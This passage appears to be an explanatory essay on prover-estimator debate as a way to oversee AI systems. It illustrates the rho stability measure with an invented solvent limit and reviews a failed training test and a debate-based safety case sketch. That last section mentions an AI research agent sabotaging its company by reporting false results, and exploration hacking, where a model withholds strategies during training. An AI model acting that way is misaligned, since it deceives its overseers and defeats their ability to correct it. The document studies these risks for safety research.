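The corrected proof uses each subclaim's overall probability and allows for errors coinciding in the worst possible way. As a result, rho is at least 1 for any argument that could fail at all. The stakes also have to rise by a factor of rho in each round, whereas the 2025 rules used a different ratio. The corrected result covers less than the original seemed to, but the idea that an estimator can answer an obfuscated argument with honest probabilities still holds.

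### Rho for the solvent limit

The following figures apply the definition of rho to the invented solvent limit, which costs $550 million a year. They do not come from the papers. A factor counts as failing if its true value is half the stated one, and an industry counts as failing if it gets no benefit.

| Argument for the limit | What reverses the conclusion | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of $900 million, the product of three factors | Any one factor fails | 3 |
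| Benefit of $1.5 billion, the product of three factors | Any two factors fail | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| Benefit of $900 million, the sum of nine industries | Any four industries fail | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| The same sum, with every estimate relying on one medical study | The study or any four industries fail | 1 + 9/4 = 3.25 |

The product in the first row has a rho of 3, the highest possible for three claims. The sum does better, with a rho of 2.25, although it has nine claims. A product of nine necessary factors would have a rho of 9. The rhos of the first-row product and the sum are much closer than their chances of failing, which were 27 percent and 0.8 percent. Those percentages assumed that failures were independent, while rho assumes that they come in the most damaging combination.

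The last row shows how a shared source affects rho. If all nine estimates use the same medical study, the sum becomes less stable than the product.

In the second row, the benefit is nearly three times the cost, so no single factor can reverse the decision. An agency could make its case more stable by proposing a rule with a larger net benefit, even if it learned nothing new about the solvent.

### A simpler version and its limits

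In October 2026 Brown-Cohen and three other researchers published simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The prover still splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. If the opponent shows that the argument's ρ is higher than the rules allow, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate moves to that subclaim. If the prover is lying, each pick has at least a 1 in ρ chance of landing on a false subclaim.

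When every level of the tree has a rho of 4 and there are three levels, the opponent finds a false leaf at least once in 64 debates on average. With 99 papers or findings under each claim, the tree would have 970,299 leaves. Running the debate 147 times would give at least a 90 percent chance of catching the lie. With a rho of 2.25 at every level, 26 debates would be enough for the same chance. At ten minutes per leaf, an official would need about four hours for 26 leaves and about 24 hours for 147. That much time is plausible for a major rule, if the official can judge the leaves at all.

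This version also improves on the older guarantees because it covers every individual question instead of an average over many, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. However, it handles only the same class of stable problems, and its designers prove that no rules can do much better if they rely only on asking people to judge particular claims. If the best argument for a conclusion has the same value of ρ at each of d levels, finding a flaw takes about ρᵈ such judgements.

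When an argument needs every step, the proof implies that debate takes no less work than checking the leaves at random. The solvent argument with four subclaims under each claim has a rho of 4 at each of its three levels, and 4³ is 64, the number of leaves. Debate is slightly worse than checking a different leaf each time, because the random debates sometimes return to a leaf the official has already checked. An official who read 58 different leaves would have the same 90 percent chance of finding the false one.

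### Sound analyses that these rules reject

A developer has to choose the value of rho that the rules assume. If it is too low, honest provers with delicate arguments lose. Take the tree of 64 leaves again, but suppose that every leaf is true and the rules assume a rho of 2. A dishonest estimator can again give the main claim a probability of 0 and each leaf a 1/64 chance of being false. The honest prover gains 1/64 when the leaf turns out to be true, but it has given up a starting payment of 1/16, so the estimator profits by lying. Setting rho at 4 removes that profit but requires as many debates as there are leaves.

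Barnes, who helped identify obfuscated arguments in 2020, made this objection in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the mathematics, but she called the title of their paper a bit misleading and did not think the method solved the original examples. In her view, the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

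Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a general method of this kind, which goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The prover gathers several pieces of evidence for a claim and accepts the conclusion that most of them support. Under the corrected measure, a majority vote among three sources that all agree has a rho of 1.5, and rho rises towards 2 with more sources.

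An agency could use this for the solvent by estimating exposure from air samples, blood tests and purchase records. But the three sources must be independent, and the debate cannot establish that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the judge must know it from outside the debate.

A developer training an AI system can, with little harm, leave a question without a stable argument out of the training set or accept that the system does not answer it. An official cannot set the question aside in this way, because if the debate on the solvent limit ends without an answer, 300,000 workers remain exposed at current levels. If the analysis was right, each year of delay also loses $350 million in net benefit.

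If a ministry adopted the October 2026 version and capped rho at 2.5, the $900 million benefit, with its rho of 3, would lose even if nobody disputed any of its figures. Most health rules would be at risk, because agencies usually calculate benefits by multiplying exposure, effect and value. The short argument about the well-run factory would pass, because a single claim has the lowest possible rho. It might still be a bad argument, since rho measures only how errors spread, not whether the claims are true or relevant.

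An official could use rho less mechanically, as a warning that an analysis needs more independent evidence, or could postpone only decisions that are hard to reverse. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends strictness by arguing that we should distrust an argument that depends on each piece of evidence and on fuzzy human judgement at each step. That is good advice about how much to believe, but a government that has to act now must also consider the consequences of being wrong either way. The earlier calculation for the solvent limit favoured approval at any probability above about 22 percent.

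### Scores over many debates and a single hearing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the scores in prover-estimator debate push both sides towards correct answers on average in the long run, but not that a judge can tell which side is right on each question.

In the tree with one false leaf, the dishonest prover's average score is zero, but it comes out slightly ahead in 63 debates out of 64. An official who held one hearing would most likely see a true leaf and a prover with a positive score. An honest prover facing a lying estimator would finish with the same score, so the official couldn't tell the two cases apart by the score. The estimator's opening probability would help only if the official knew whether the estimator was honest.

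A department that judged the same two advisors hundreds of times could keep a running total of gains and losses. It would expect one false leaf for every 64 debates like this one, and the resulting loss would cancel the prover's earlier gains. But ministries decide few questions of any one kind, and their advisors change. The method is better suited to the original plan of using debate for training, though officials would then have to trust that the training had worked.

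### The first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator were separate copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is very small by current standards. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged each leaf (a claim not broken down further) several times, and the majority vote decided the result.

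Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates on each sampled question. The estimator learned after every round from the squared difference between its stated probability for each subclaim and the judges' verdict. The prover learned every fifth round by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. This schedule roughly follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator several times for each prover update.

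Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 percent, the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and the model hardly changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The 8-billion version needed 200 gigabytes of memory and four days for 120 rounds.

A transcript from the 3-billion version suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator put nearly everything at about 50 percent, although it could read the passage. These errors then reinforced one another. Incoherent subclaims were hard to judge, so the verdicts were noisy and the estimator learned little from them.

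Guan and Hou conclude that rules under which honesty is the best strategy do not guarantee that training will find that strategy. They call the failure structural and say that it does not come merely from the size of the models. Their evidence is too thin to support that claim, since they list small models and shallow trees among the likely causes and tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters. They describe an ordinary recursive debate as a point of comparison but report no results for it. They also built no test with hidden flaws, and the models failed before reaching that stage, so the experiment could not test whether the method resists obfuscated arguments.

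Guan and Hou's training was easier than a real debate in one respect, because the estimator received a verdict on every subclaim it rated, while the theory allows a judgement only on the final leaf. In a real policy debate nobody could supply verdicts on the intermediate subclaims, because they are too large to judge. For the next attempt, Guan and Hou propose to check first that the leaf verdicts are reliable, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and add obfuscated arguments only after ordinary debates work.

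Their general worry has theoretical support. Lechner and colleagues point out that most work on debate assumes the players already know how the judge decides, and leaves out how they learn it. They construct problems in which two debaters who each try to win never learn the right answers, however long they train, while two who cooperate in questioning the judge make only a fixed number of mistakes. These constructed examples do not describe prover-estimator debate in particular, but they show that a game can have an honest solution that opponents never reach by playing it.

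Irving explains the lack of evidence differently. In the comments on the 2025 post, he wrote that later experiments on supervising AI systems have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped to build sets of questions designed to provoke them. Barnes suggested running fewer, deeper experiments with well-trained judges and requiring them to reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies look only for a measurable gain over a baseline.

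### Safety cases that rely on debate

The UK AI Security Institute has sketched how a company could use debate in a safety case, the kind of structured safety argument that the defence ministry had for the Nimrod. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company would have to defend four claims:

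- Training has brought the system close to the best strategy in the debate game.
- A system that plays this strategy gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps that share small.
- The company can tolerate that many errors.

The second claim depends on solving the problem of obfuscated arguments. The sketch assumes a solution and names prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished, as the likely one. It therefore predates the correction to the theorem, though it says the same structure should work with other rules. It also assumes that arguments are stable. On questions where they are not stable, the system would give no answer, which the sketch treats as safe but of little use if it happens often.

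The sketch also assumes that the people who judge the leaves usually get them right. If they share a bias, such as a tendency to believe hopeful claims, a prover can choose subclaims that exploit it. Irving has called this a big issue, and he worries in particular that people like to believe new safety methods will work. The sketch further assumes that the system does not hold back during training. A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. According to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and nobody could make a strong safety argument along these lines today.

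The fourth claim is the hardest to apply to government. In the sketch, the agent handles only research questions without value judgements and runs in a sealed data centre. It works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report and starts again from a clean copy. No single mistake can do much damage, and further training can correct a pattern of mistakes. An official deciding on the solvent limit makes one decision that affects 300,000 people. That decision depends partly on how much preventing a case of disease is worth, and the official may not learn for 20 years whether it was wrong.
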